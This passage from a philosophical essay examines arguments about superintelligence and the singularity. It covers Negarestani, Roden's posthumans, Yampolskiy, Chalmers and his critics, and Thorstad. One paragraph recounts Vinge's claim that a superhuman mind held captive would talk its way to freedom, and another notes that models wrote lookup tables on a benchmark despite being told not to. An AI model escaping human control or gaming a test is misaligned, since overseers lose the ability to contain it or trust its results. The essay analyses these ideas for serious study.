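Le ends his article by saying that the matter calls for demonstration instead of discussion and that "only time will tell". Negarestani thinks this is a way to avoid objections. In his view, Land treats winning as justification, when a market price or a victory shows only what happened under certain conditions. At the book's launch, he had also asked why Land needs to care who supports or resists capitalism if it really drives itself towards superintelligence.

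We can wait to see whether a powerful machine appears, but we can't tell whether it is more intelligent than people, or better in some other way, unless somebody has said what would count. Negarestani is right about that, though much of his essay attacks Land's style, politics and admirers, which has no bearing on whether a mind without language is possible. He also asserts that intelligence nobody could make intelligible isn't intelligence. As a definition, this does little to resolve the disagreement, because Land could choose another word for the thing he expects.

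Land finds Negarestani too attached to human reason. *The philosophical disability of reason*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, criticizes him from the opposite side, grouping him with thinkers who confine philosophical thought mainly to computation.

### Machines that prove theorems

Negarestani published his book before large language models became widely known, and the Effective Altruism Forum's reviewer notes that it contains little about deep learning, the method behind them. These models first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. Their developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In 2026, systems trained largely in these two ways proved major theorems. That seems to be a problem for Negarestani's view that induction cannot amount to general intelligence.

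It doesn't refute him, though, because these systems didn't learn by induction alone. Much of the writing they learned from records people giving reasons, raising objections and correcting mistakes. Reinforcement learning then applied a standard of success that people had chosen. In this respect the systems resemble Kanzi among its talking companions more than a solitary robot watching the world. The proofs are also deductive, however the systems learned to find them. Negarestani told Mackay in 2018 that statistical and computational methods could capture conceptual thought, provided they combined several levels of description and several models of computation. He denied only that a single specialised algorithm could do it.

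His account of how a mind develops has held up less well. Kanzi perceives a world before learning to talk about it, whereas a language model can learn from text without having perceived anything the text describes. The model also doesn't have to join a community while it learns, because it can learn from a written record of other people's conversations. *A Darkness unto Itself*, another piece on Triple Ampersand, concedes much of this. It defends the book's account as a criterion for rational agency, but no longer as a description of the path that AI is likely to take. It suggests that current systems can become much better at acting without becoming fully rational.

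According to the website *Book Summaries*, Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models have separated language as a system of signs from human thought, and that they capture language's structure and style before its connection to the world. If so, learning a language contributes less to having a mind than Negarestani supposed. A system's ability to prove theorems is weak evidence either way, because it can prove things about numbers without connecting any word to a physical object.

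Whether the systems belong in the space of reasons depends on how they respond to objections. Suppose a system proves a theorem using an intermediate result that a mathematician then shows to be false. A system bound by norms would withdraw the theorem, find everything else that relied on the false result, and stop using it. If the system apologised but later used the result again, it would have learned only how mathematicians talk.

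Negarestani doubts that today's models qualify as intelligent. In his 2025 essay he writes that a model doesn't remember its origins as its own past, and that it projects futures "it cannot want". But he follows Hegel in defining intelligence by what it does. If a system defended its claims, withdrew them when it should and revised its aims for good reasons, he would have to identify something else it failed to do or accept it as a rational agent. Accepting it would affect how people may use it, because he thinks they must not treat an agent that can bind itself by norms as a tool.

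*Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, a 2024 paper, argues that ChatGPT isn't a thinker because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. The claim about evidence concerned the ChatGPT of that time. A system that finds a correct proof of a hard theorem has responded correctly to at least mathematical reasons, so applying the argument to newer systems requires testing them again.

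Negarestani's defenders may also be tempted to credit every success of a language model to the human language it learned from and blame every failure on its lack of norms. That would make their view impossible to refute, so they need to say what evidence would count against it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero comes closest so far to testing Negarestani's claim that a mind needs a shared language. In 2017 it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat the strongest existing programs. It shows that a machine can excel at a task without learning a language. But people gave AlphaZero the rules and defined what counted as winning, and it never revised either. A machine would refute Negarestani's claim if it learned without human language or human scoring, then set goals in many different fields and revised them when they turned out badly. The systems that proved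 theorems in 2026 can't settle the question, because they learned from human writing.

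## Could a future mind be beyond human concepts?

Negarestani believes in a "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible", as Moynihan quotes him, so he expects any future mind to give and ask for reasons. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, thinks nobody can know this. He argues that technology could produce agents that have no language, follow no norms and share little with people apart from their origin. If he is right, people may be unable to describe such agents until they exist.

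### The disconnection thesis

Roden calls these agents *posthumans*. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he defines them by their independence from human society rather than by the loss of some essential human quality, as the word suggests, because he doubts that such a quality exists.

His definition starts from a system he calls the *Wide Human*. It consists of people and the things that both depend on their way of life and contribute to it, such as cities, farm animals and toothbrushes. A *wide descendant* is anything that arises from part of this system through a technical process, or from another wide descendant. Examples could include a child with edited genes, an uploaded mind or an AI. According to the *disconnection thesis*, a wide descendant is posthuman if technical change has taken it out of the Wide Human, so that it can function independently, or if it descends from something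 that left in this way.

Independence is different from intelligence. A superintelligence that worked for people and needed them to run its power stations would still belong to the Wide Human. A much less intelligent machine could qualify as posthuman if it mined its own materials, built copies of itself and pursued purposes nobody had given it, though Roden thinks beings less capable than humans are unlikely to become independent. He noted in 2013 that AI systems needed people to build, maintain and power them, and they still do.

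Roden claims only that posthumans are possible, not that they would be better than people. Evolution has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and he sees no reason to think new forms will stop appearing now. One of his examples is a group of human descendants who share a rich form of thought without language. They might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as that snow is white, and gain an ability that people have no word for. It would be hard to say whether they were more intelligent than humans or less.

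### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

How strange posthumans could be depends on whether every agent must meet some condition that humans also meet. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden gives the name *bounded posthumanism* to the view that people can know of such conditions, and he sets it out as an argument:

1. Certain conditions on thought and action apply to every agent.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these conditions apply to all agents.
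3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can work out that all agents meet the conditions.
5. Posthumans would be agents.

It follows that people can already know something about how posthumans would think. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann, for example, holds that an agent must be able to reflect on itself as a member of a community. If so, even robots with strange bodies and habits would be social beings and would probably speak a language.

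*Unbounded posthumanism* denies that anyone can know such conditions in advance. Posthumans may turn out to be sociable and talkative, but Roden thinks people will have to find out.

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale makes a good case for the bounded view in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*. He argues that animals process information in ways that evolved for particular problems, whereas language can represent any problem. People's feel for weight, for instance, is reliable only in the Earth's gravity. The concept of mass, which physicists define by its relation to force and acceleration, also lets them calculate how things will move on the Moon. Wolfendale thinks this kind of reason could exist in entirely alien bodies, so a bounded posthuman might look nothing like a person. His example shows how people got beyond the limits of their animal habits, but bounded posthumanism also requires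 that language be the only way to do so.

### Roden's case against Brandom

Brandom gives one of the most detailed accounts of why a thinker needs a community. He developed it partly in response to Daniel Dennett, who proposed that something has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. By this test, a frog catching flies has beliefs. Brandom objects that attributing a belief is itself an act of thought, so Dennett still has to explain what makes someone an interpreter, able to attribute beliefs at all. Brandom's own answer is that interpreters belong to a community whose members keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to say. On his view, the frog has beliefs only in the sense that such interpreters attribute them to it.

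Roden asks where the community's norms come from. Brandom can't identify a norm with a pattern of behaviour, because past behaviour fits many patterns, just as the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. In Saul Kripke's example, someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit an invented rule that gives the normal sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. How she would answer other questions doesn't settle which rule she follows either, because she might be inclined to make mistakes.

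Brandom therefore holds that norms arise when creatures treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect, which he thinks they could do before they had language. In one of his examples, a ticket-taker lets ticket-holders through a door, and this treatment makes a ticket count as permission to enter. Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, replies that the ticket-taker's behaviour also fits many rules. Perhaps the rule admits only ticket-holders born within five miles, or bars everyone and the ticket-taker is making a mistake. To say which rule applies, Brandom has to credit the ticket-taker with a judgement about who may enter, but the ability to make judgements is what he set out to explain.

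A defender could say that a rule applies if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and aware of all the relevant behaviour, would judge that it does. But this raises the question Brandom himself asked Dennett, which is what an interpreter is. Roden concludes that a theory that doesn't answer this question can't set limits on all possible minds.

This criticism shows that Brandom's account is unfinished, but it doesn't show that a mind without norms is possible. Brandom may be right that thinkers need norms even if he can't explain how norms began, just as farmers knew that calves resemble their parents long before anyone could explain inheritance. But the farmers had seen thousands of calves, while Brandom can study only human thinkers and perhaps machines that learned from human writing. Until he has a good explanation, his claim that every possible agent needs norms is a guess.

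Other philosophers have looked for universal conditions in experience itself. Edmund Husserl thought that reflecting on how time seems to flow could reveal a structure that any experience of a world must have. In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), Roden answers that having an experience may give people very little understanding of it. Time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can check this by examining the flow at ever finer intervals, just as nobody can remember very fine differences in colour. If people know so little about the structure of their own experience, they can't use it to work out what every mind must be like.

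### An agent that can rewrite itself

Roden's most extreme example is the *hyperplastic*, an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing its agency or its ability to make further changes. He assumes that beliefs and desires depend on an agent's physical state but that nobody can infer them from it. A hyperplastic planning to alter itself therefore couldn't work out what it would believe or want afterwards. Roden concludes that the concepts of belief and desire would be useless to it, and that people couldn't interpret it in those terms either.

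The inference is weak, because people normally work out each other's beliefs from what they do and say, not from the state of their brains. A hyperplastic could likewise copy itself, alter the copy and see how it behaved. This would fail only if the changes came too fast for anyone to observe a stable pattern. Roden admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and he uses the example to question assumptions about agency, not to prove anything.

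He also doesn't think that posthumans must stay mysterious. He argued in 2013 that, without a human essence, there is no fixed set of things that humans could never understand. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who can think in both human and posthuman ways. Posthumans could therefore be beyond the concepts people have now but still understandable through concepts people could acquire.

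### Learning by making

Roden expects a disconnection to be *diachronically emergent*, meaning that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. No forecaster in the nineteenth century could have predicted that programmers would build on George Boole and Gottlob Frege's work on formal logic and transform the world's economy. After one disconnection, people might be able to predict others of the same kind. Before that, Roden thinks, speculation about imagined technologies gives "no substantive information about posthuman lives".

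He concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves, because they ought to evaluate what their technology might lead to and can evaluate posthumans only once some exist. He replies to those who urge caution that evidence of danger will appear only when a technology is close to causing a disconnection, so even cautious people have to get that close.

This understates the risk. If the only way to find out whether a berry is deadly is to eat it, a sensible person leaves it alone. Roden also allows that a disconnection could happen gradually, which supports the cautious side, because people could study machines that had become slightly independent and stop there.

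### What makes it an agent?

If nothing constrains the description of a posthuman, it is unclear why Roden calls it an agent. He doesn't want to count an abandoned ship as posthuman, though it too has stopped serving human purposes. Roden presents the problem as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla maintains that some agents might be unrecognisable as agents. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept can't cover things that nobody could apply it to.

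Roden's best answer is a minimal account of agency, in which an agent is a system that maintains itself by using its surroundings. He calls this capacity *functional autonomy*. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. His examples of possible agents in *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* include a solitary superintelligence that only wants to make paperclips and a vast computer that drains the energy of a star, neither of which needs language or company. The abandoned ship isn't an agent, because it does nothing to stop itself rusting.

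This account also provides a reply to Scylla. Astronomers can sensibly say that there are planets no telescope will ever detect, because they know what would make something a planet. Functional autonomy similarly specifies what would make something an agent, whether or not anyone could recognise it. The boundary is vague, since even a candle flame keeps itself burning by melting more wax, but Roden could count the flame as an extremely feeble agent.

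By 2018, he doubted even this condition. A hyperplastic might have no fixed boundary or structure to preserve, so it is unclear what maintaining itself would mean. He also argued that Charybdis's principle captures only what people call agents today, which is little help in thinking about a future without people. But he acknowledged that without a definite concept of an agent, the disconnection thesis gives no way to tell when a disconnection has happened. The claim that posthumans are possible is then nearly empty, because nobody could say what would make it true. Roden's view is easier to defend if he keeps the minimal account. It would then have one limit, but a much looser one than language or shared norms.

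### Possibility without detail

Even with that bound, the space of possible agents is enormous. Roden has answered several arguments that seemed to rule out a very alien mind, which supports the claim that one could exist but doesn't help anyone predict what it would do. A writer who calls a future mind beyond all human concepts can't also predict that it will be hostile or kind. Roden's position resembles sceptical theism, the view that people are in no position to judge God's reasons.

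Fiction can hide this difficulty. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents grind inhabited planets into raw material and trade too fast for conscious beings to keep up. Roden points out that Stross, as the author, can decide that this future is dreadful. People who met real posthumans would have to work out for themselves what they were dealing with.

Bostrom's argument about useful intermediate goals still holds, because it concerns agents that pursue final goals, and Roden's paperclip-maker is such an agent. But Roden gives no evidence that the machines people build will be agents of that kind.

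### Vinge's wall and Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge thought that superior intelligence alone would make the future unknowable. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they couldn't know. He could describe what would happen a month or two after the singularity only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

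In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove a related claim, that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its final goals. He argued that a person who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be equally intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

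Yampolskiy's proof leaves a lot of room for prediction. A weak chess player can predict a champion's next move when only one move is legal. Someone could also predict a program's decisions by running an exact copy of it, although Yampolskiy could reply that the copy would then be doing the thinking. He has shown, roughly, that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions by their own reasoning. He accepts that they could still do better than chance, and that they can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

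Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe. This doesn't follow just from our inability to predict an AI's steps. Nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, but the program is harmless if all it can do is choose moves. The conclusion also depends on what else a system can do, and Yampolskiy thinks most routes to any desirable state of the world are unsafe.

### Losing to Kasparov

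An amateur who plays Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can be almost certain that she will lose, even though she can't foresee his moves. If she could always foresee them, she would play as well as he does.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky separated these two kinds of prediction by imagining a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would have guessed the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov was better meant assigning high probability to final positions in which Kasparov had won. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can be confident of arriving without knowing any of the turns in advance, or even where in the city the trip began.

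Vinge's essay contains a prediction of this sort too. He argued that people couldn't keep a superhuman mind locked up. A prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, surely find some "helpful advice" that happened to free them. Vinge predicts the escape without saying what the advice would be, so even he thought people could predict something about a superhuman mind.

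All these predictions assume a known goal. The amateur expects to lose because Kasparov is trying to win. If Kasparov had decided to let a child beat him at a charity event, his skill would make the child's victory more certain. For the other predictions to hold, Vinge's prisoner has to want to leave, and the driver has to want his passenger to catch the flight, as Yudkowsky says. The driver must also plan well and know the city.

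Chess also has features that dealings between people and machines might lack. If Kasparov wins, his opponent loses, but a machine could achieve many goals without harming anyone. Kasparov has a long record of games, whereas a superintelligence would start with none. Chess is also complicated enough to reward extra skill. A superintelligence could only draw against a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. So anyone who uses chess to argue that people would lose to a superintelligence has to show that its goals would conflict with human goals and that greater intelligence would decide the contest.

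Some writers have tried to narrow down the goals a superintelligence might have. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested asking what values its makers would have, because it might reshape the world to fit them. This works only if the makers succeed in giving it their values. Yampolskiy also quotes contributors to the website Arbital, who imagine finding a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. People could infer that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. They would then know something about the machine's needs, but not whether it threatened them.

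A few predictions don't depend on a machine's goals. For example, no machine could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, however intelligent it became. If people couldn't identify any goals in a hyperplastic, such physical limits might be all they could predict about it.

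## Is belief in a singularity a matter of faith?

Roden and Yampolskiy doubt that people could predict much of what a superintelligence would do. Chalmers's 2010 argument avoids most of that difficulty because he concludes only that a superintelligence will exist. Three critics replied that even this belief is *fideism*, meaning belief held on faith, without proof or observation to support it.

### Three steps to superintelligence

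Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argues as follows, and he qualifies every line with the words "absent defeaters":

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

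"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a worldwide ban or a general loss of interest could be a defeater.

Writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. That reading would make the argument nearly worthless, since anybody can predict that something will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers's definition rules that reading out. If people tried hard for centuries to build AI and failed because the task was beyond them, his first premise would be false, and he couldn't attribute the failure to a defeater. He admits that a lack of resources is harder to classify,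 since it could count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the capacity.

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, the result will be AI. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings, and he admitted that these estimates weren't science.

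Chalmers also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, through extraordinary luck, and that anyone who looks back at the process must live on one of them. All three accept that octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are some evidence that it didn't take so much luck. Chalmers nevertheless relied mainly on emulation.

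The step from AI to AI+ requires an *extendible* method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Most software can be extended this way, but brain emulation can't, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Emulation is Chalmers's best reason to expect AI but gives little reason to expect AI+, so he has to add that emulated brains running on fast computers would help people find a better method. The final step assumes that more intelligent designers can design proportionately more intelligent machines, and he considers this assumption the most promising point for an opponent to attack.

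### The charge of fideism

The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, charged that belief in a singularity is a matter of faith in a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They begin with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning that it was coming. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. They place the singularity in the same class, though they don't claim that it is supernatural.

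Some ordinary predictions also concern things that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. A pandemic in the 2080s from a virus nobody has seen yet would fit that description, but epidemiologists who think one is likely aren't relying on faith. Whether belief in a singularity is a matter of faith therefore depends on how good the evidence for it is.

To grade evidence, the critics borrow a nine-point scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its midpoint is "counterbalanced". Four levels lie below that, down to "certainly false", and four lie above it:

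| Level | Example or test |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | A healthy, sober person sees a cup in front of her |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Roughly what a jury needs to convict someone of murder |
| Probable | Worth betting on, but not enough to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person wouldn't bet either way |

The critics recognise three bases for believing in an important event that is unseen and distant in time. A *rationalist* has a valid deductive argument for it whose premises are all at least probable. An *empiricist* has perceived the event or being, perhaps with some deduction added. A *fideist* believes with little or no evidence, so every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is no more likely to be true than false. This definition relies on the *weakest-link principle*, that an argument is only as strong as its weakest part.

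In an earlier abstract with the same title as the chapter, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord defined fideism more narrowly, as believing with no evidence or even against hard evidence. The chapter's definition also covers someone with two excellent premises and one with an even chance of being true, which is a much milder fault.

Chalmers's argument is valid, so the critics attack its premises, especially the prediction of human-level AI. They argue that this prediction isn't certain, evident, beyond reasonable doubt or even probable, so believing it can only be a matter of faith. But they are attacking a more ambitious version of his argument. It omits the defeaters, and it allows less than a century for superintelligence to arrive, because the critics think "within centuries" stretches too far beyond the foreseeable future. Chalmers guessed that emulation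 alone might take as long as three centuries, so a reader could reject the critics' version and still accept his.

### Do minds exceed Turing machines?

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time and has unlimited memory. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The critics ask readers to suppose that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines, while AI and the process of creating it are not. AI could then never reach the human level. Since this supposition contains no contradiction, they conclude that the arrival of human-level AI isn't certain. They add that nobody has refuted the supposition beyond reasonable doubt, so the arrival of human-level AI isn't beyond reasonable doubt either.

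The critics are right that the prediction isn't certain, but Chalmers never said it was. Their second conclusion needs more than a consistent story. A defence lawyer can always suggest that the accused has an unknown twin, but jurors may ignore this unless there is some sign of one. The critics refer readers to Selmer Bringsjord's earlier books and papers for the case that minds can do more than Turing machines.

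Eden and colleagues published a reply by the futurist writer Michael Anissimov, who thinks decades of cognitive science support the opposite view. He argues that intelligence consists of many rough-and-ready algorithms, and that a Turing machine can run any algorithm. He also calls the critics' supposition *human exceptionalism*, the belief that people have something special that no machine could copy, and notes that science has overturned such beliefs before.

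His point about algorithms is useful, although anyone who thinks minds can do more than Turing machines will deny that intelligence consists only of algorithms. His point about exceptionalism is weaker. People have often been wrong about what makes humans special, but that doesn't show they are wrong this time.

Chalmers gave a better answer in reply to a similar argument by Selmer Bringsjord. If human minds exceed Turing machines, they presumably do so through some natural process in the brain. Engineers could then try to use the same process in an artificial system. To show that human-level AI is impossible, a critic would have to explain why brains can use this process and machines can't.

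### What would make a machine more intelligent?

The critics also doubt that Chalmers's premises are even probable, because believers don't explain what makes one system more intelligent than another. They don't accept speed as an answer, and wouldn't be impressed by aliens who played perfect chess only because they had fast enough hardware to run a method people already know. They want believers to identify the functions each kind of mind can compute, and report finding no such account.

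This is the wrong way to measure intelligence. As Chalmers points out, mice and Einstein may both fall within the limits of a Turing machine, and a measure that can't separate them is of little use. Speed can also make an enormous difference. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. Vinge similarly imagines a machine that converses as well as a person and is then sped up greatly. He calls this "weak superhumanity" because he expects superhuman minds to be more than fast.

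In the 2010 paper the critics were attacking, Chalmers also showed how to restate the argument without using the word "intelligence". This version requires an ability that helps whoever has it build systems with more of the same ability. His example is programming, since better programmers might write systems that program better still. Anyone who uses this version has to show that other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, would improve along with programming.

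### Multiplying uncertain steps

When several uncertain steps must all succeed, their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of AI at 0.9. If AI arrives, she gives AI+ a chance of 0.8, and if AI+ arrives, she gives AI++ a chance of 0.7.

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Out of 1,000 such cases, 900 would reach AI, 720 would reach AI+ and 504 would reach superintelligence.

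The weakest step in this argument has a probability of 0.7, so the weakest-link principle makes the argument look stronger than it is. A chain can't be more probable than its weakest step, but it can be much less probable. The critics' definitions can even rank two arguments in the wrong order. Three steps of 0.6 each give a chain with a probability of about 0.22, but a person who believes the conclusion counts as a rationalist because every premise is probable. Steps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 give about 0.45. That conclusion is twice as likely to be true, but a person who believes it counts as a fideist because one premise has a probability of only 0.5.

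Sceptics can misuse multiplication too. The 0.8 in the example is the chance of AI+ if AI already exists. Her overall chance of AI+ is 0.72, and of AI++ 0.504. Someone who multiplied the three overall chances, 0.9, 0.72 and 0.504, would get 0.33, which is too low because it counts the same doubts more than once.

Chalmers's qualifications also affect the estimate. If the forecaster assumed that there are no defeaters when she chose her numbers, and she gives that assumption a 0.8 chance of being true, her total falls to about 0.4. The chance that superintelligence comes eventually would be higher, because it might also arrive later than Chalmers's schedule allows.

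A forecaster who estimates the probability of superintelligence at about 0.5 and calls the chance roughly even is neither claiming certainty nor relying on faith, because her confidence matches her reasons. If she announced that superintelligence was definitely coming, or that it definitely wasn't, she would be going well beyond those reasons, and "faith" would be a fair description.

### A milestone from 2012

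Vinge also replied to the critics, but he didn't try to offer a proof. He wrote that pure reasoning is little use outside mathematics, and that forecasters can rarely do experiments as scientists do. He thought they should instead consider several scenarios and watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that could guide further plans. He didn't mind if some of the people involved were fideists, because without some faith, entrepreneurs would fail less but also innovate less.

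This is good advice for planners, but describing a scenario doesn't make it likely. An entrepreneur's faith may help her keep working after a setback, but it isn't evidence that her product will succeed. Vinge's method can support a belief only if someone checks the benchmarks and finds that machines have reached them.

The critics had supplied their own benchmark. They wrote that no machine in 2012 could take a standard mathematical definition of a function on the natural numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the number of divisors of *n*, so that *f*(12) = 6, a student could write a loop that tries every number from 1 to *n* and counts those that divide *n* exactly. Vinge called this an interesting milestone and thought the computers and software of 2012 could probably manage it about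 as well as people.

The critics' wording covers any precisely defined function, which asks too much of anybody because no program can compute some of these functions. A fair test uses the kind of function assigned to students. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) describes a huge number of functions, many of them harder than those. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (2024) reported that every model tested did badly on the harder sequences. Models often wrote lookup tables, which list known answers, even when told not to.

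By 2026 the situation had changed. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro descriptions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it wrote a program from each in one attempt, without feedback from any tool. They kept the programs that reproduced the encyclopedia's values and agreed with a second, independent program on every input from 0 to 200 and on six larger ones. They then chose 200 of the resulting pairs at random and produced computer-checked proofs that the two programs in each pair agree on every possible input. Because they discarded the failures, their sample doesn't show how often the model succeeds. But they call the task "now easy" and report that current models usually write correct code at the first attempt.

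The second program in each pair came from an automated search. According to *Sequencelib* (2026), that search produced definitions for 27,987 of the encyclopedia's sequences. The search worked from lists of values instead of definitions, so its task differed from the one the critics set.

Machines have therefore passed the milestone, at least for the simple functions the critics had in mind, which removes much of the critics' evidence against human-level AI. They had written that people perceive nothing to suggest it is coming, noting that machines lagged behind people in programming and behind a bright toddler in conversation. They also argued that AI looked highly unlikely because the field had been at work since Aristotle and still couldn't match a mediocre novice programmer, though they conceded that this wasn't much of an argument. Counting from Aristotle exaggerates the delay, since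 programmable electronic computers were less than seventy years old in 2012.

The success doesn't show that people who believed in a singularity in 2012 had good reasons to, just as winning a bet doesn't show that the bet was wise. It also provides much less support for the later steps in Chalmers's argument than for the first. In the earlier example, even if human-level AI were certain, the chance of superintelligence would rise only from 0.504 to 0.56, because the other two steps would be as uncertain as before.

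Lin and Chen also found a limit on what these programs show. They asked six language models to prove that the two programs in each of 200 pairs were equivalent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written one program in every pair, proved none, and no other model proved more than three. Standard automated methods proved 21. Lin and Chen compare a model that writes code without being able to reason about it to a student who has memorised worked examples.

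The result supports a narrower sceptical claim, that writing a correct program doesn't require much ability to reason about programs. But the tests covered only models with freely available weights, and those models had no tools to check or correct their proofs. Other AI systems proved major theorems in 2026, so the result doesn't show that machines in general can't reason this way.

### Hopes of living forever

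In another chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the hope of living forever as software with religious hopes of resurrection. Bostrom has described posthuman life as a joy beyond imagination, much as the medieval rabbi Maimonides described the world to come. Proudfoot suggests that such hopes relieve people's fear of death, but she accepts that this doesn't make the singularity hypothesis false.

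Proudfoot's best example of faith is Kurzweil's belief about survival. Kurzweil thinks that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which a computer could preserve. But he also accepts that a copy of his pattern made while he was alive wouldn't be him, even if he then died. Proudfoot points out that this contradicts his theory, and that he keeps the theory anyway. Chalmers's three steps don't depend on this theory, because superintelligent machines could exist even if no person could survive as software.

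## What evidence would show that self-improvement accelerates?

Chalmers thought the last of his three steps, from machines somewhat better than people to superintelligence, was the most promising one to challenge, and Thorstad challenges it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human levels of it. But he doubts that they would then improve themselves faster and faster for long enough to far surpass people.

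The hypothesis he rejects is that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until machines controlled humanity's future. Ordinary growth is far too slow for that. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

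Thorstad calls the claim that self-improvement accelerates extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we consider the evidence for it. He argues that accelerating growth is unusual and that fast growth often slows down. Believers therefore need many excellent reasons to expect acceleration, and showing that physics allows it is not enough.

### Why growth might slow down

Research tends to get harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Moore's law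 held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that machines can't escape this problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

But progress also depends on how many researchers there are. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. If the number and skill of these researchers grow faster than the problems get harder, progress will still speed up. Thorstad notes that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. His examples show that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

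He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can cut nine-tenths of a program's running time to almost nothing but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the program can become at most ten times faster. In AI development, the part that can't be sped up might be mining materials, building factories, generating power, or running an algorithm that is already close to the best possible. This argument implies a limit on the speed of self-improvement, but not on how far it can go. The limit could still allow rapid progress, since research at ten times its usual speed would fit a decade of progress into a year.

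Physical limits mostly affect hardware. Chips with more transistors need more power and can overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Software has had more room to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

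Thorstad's final reason is that large increases in computing power produce only small gains in intelligence. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But a gain can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends less on which scale we call "intelligence" than on how much faster a better machine can improve the next one.

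### Bostrom's equation

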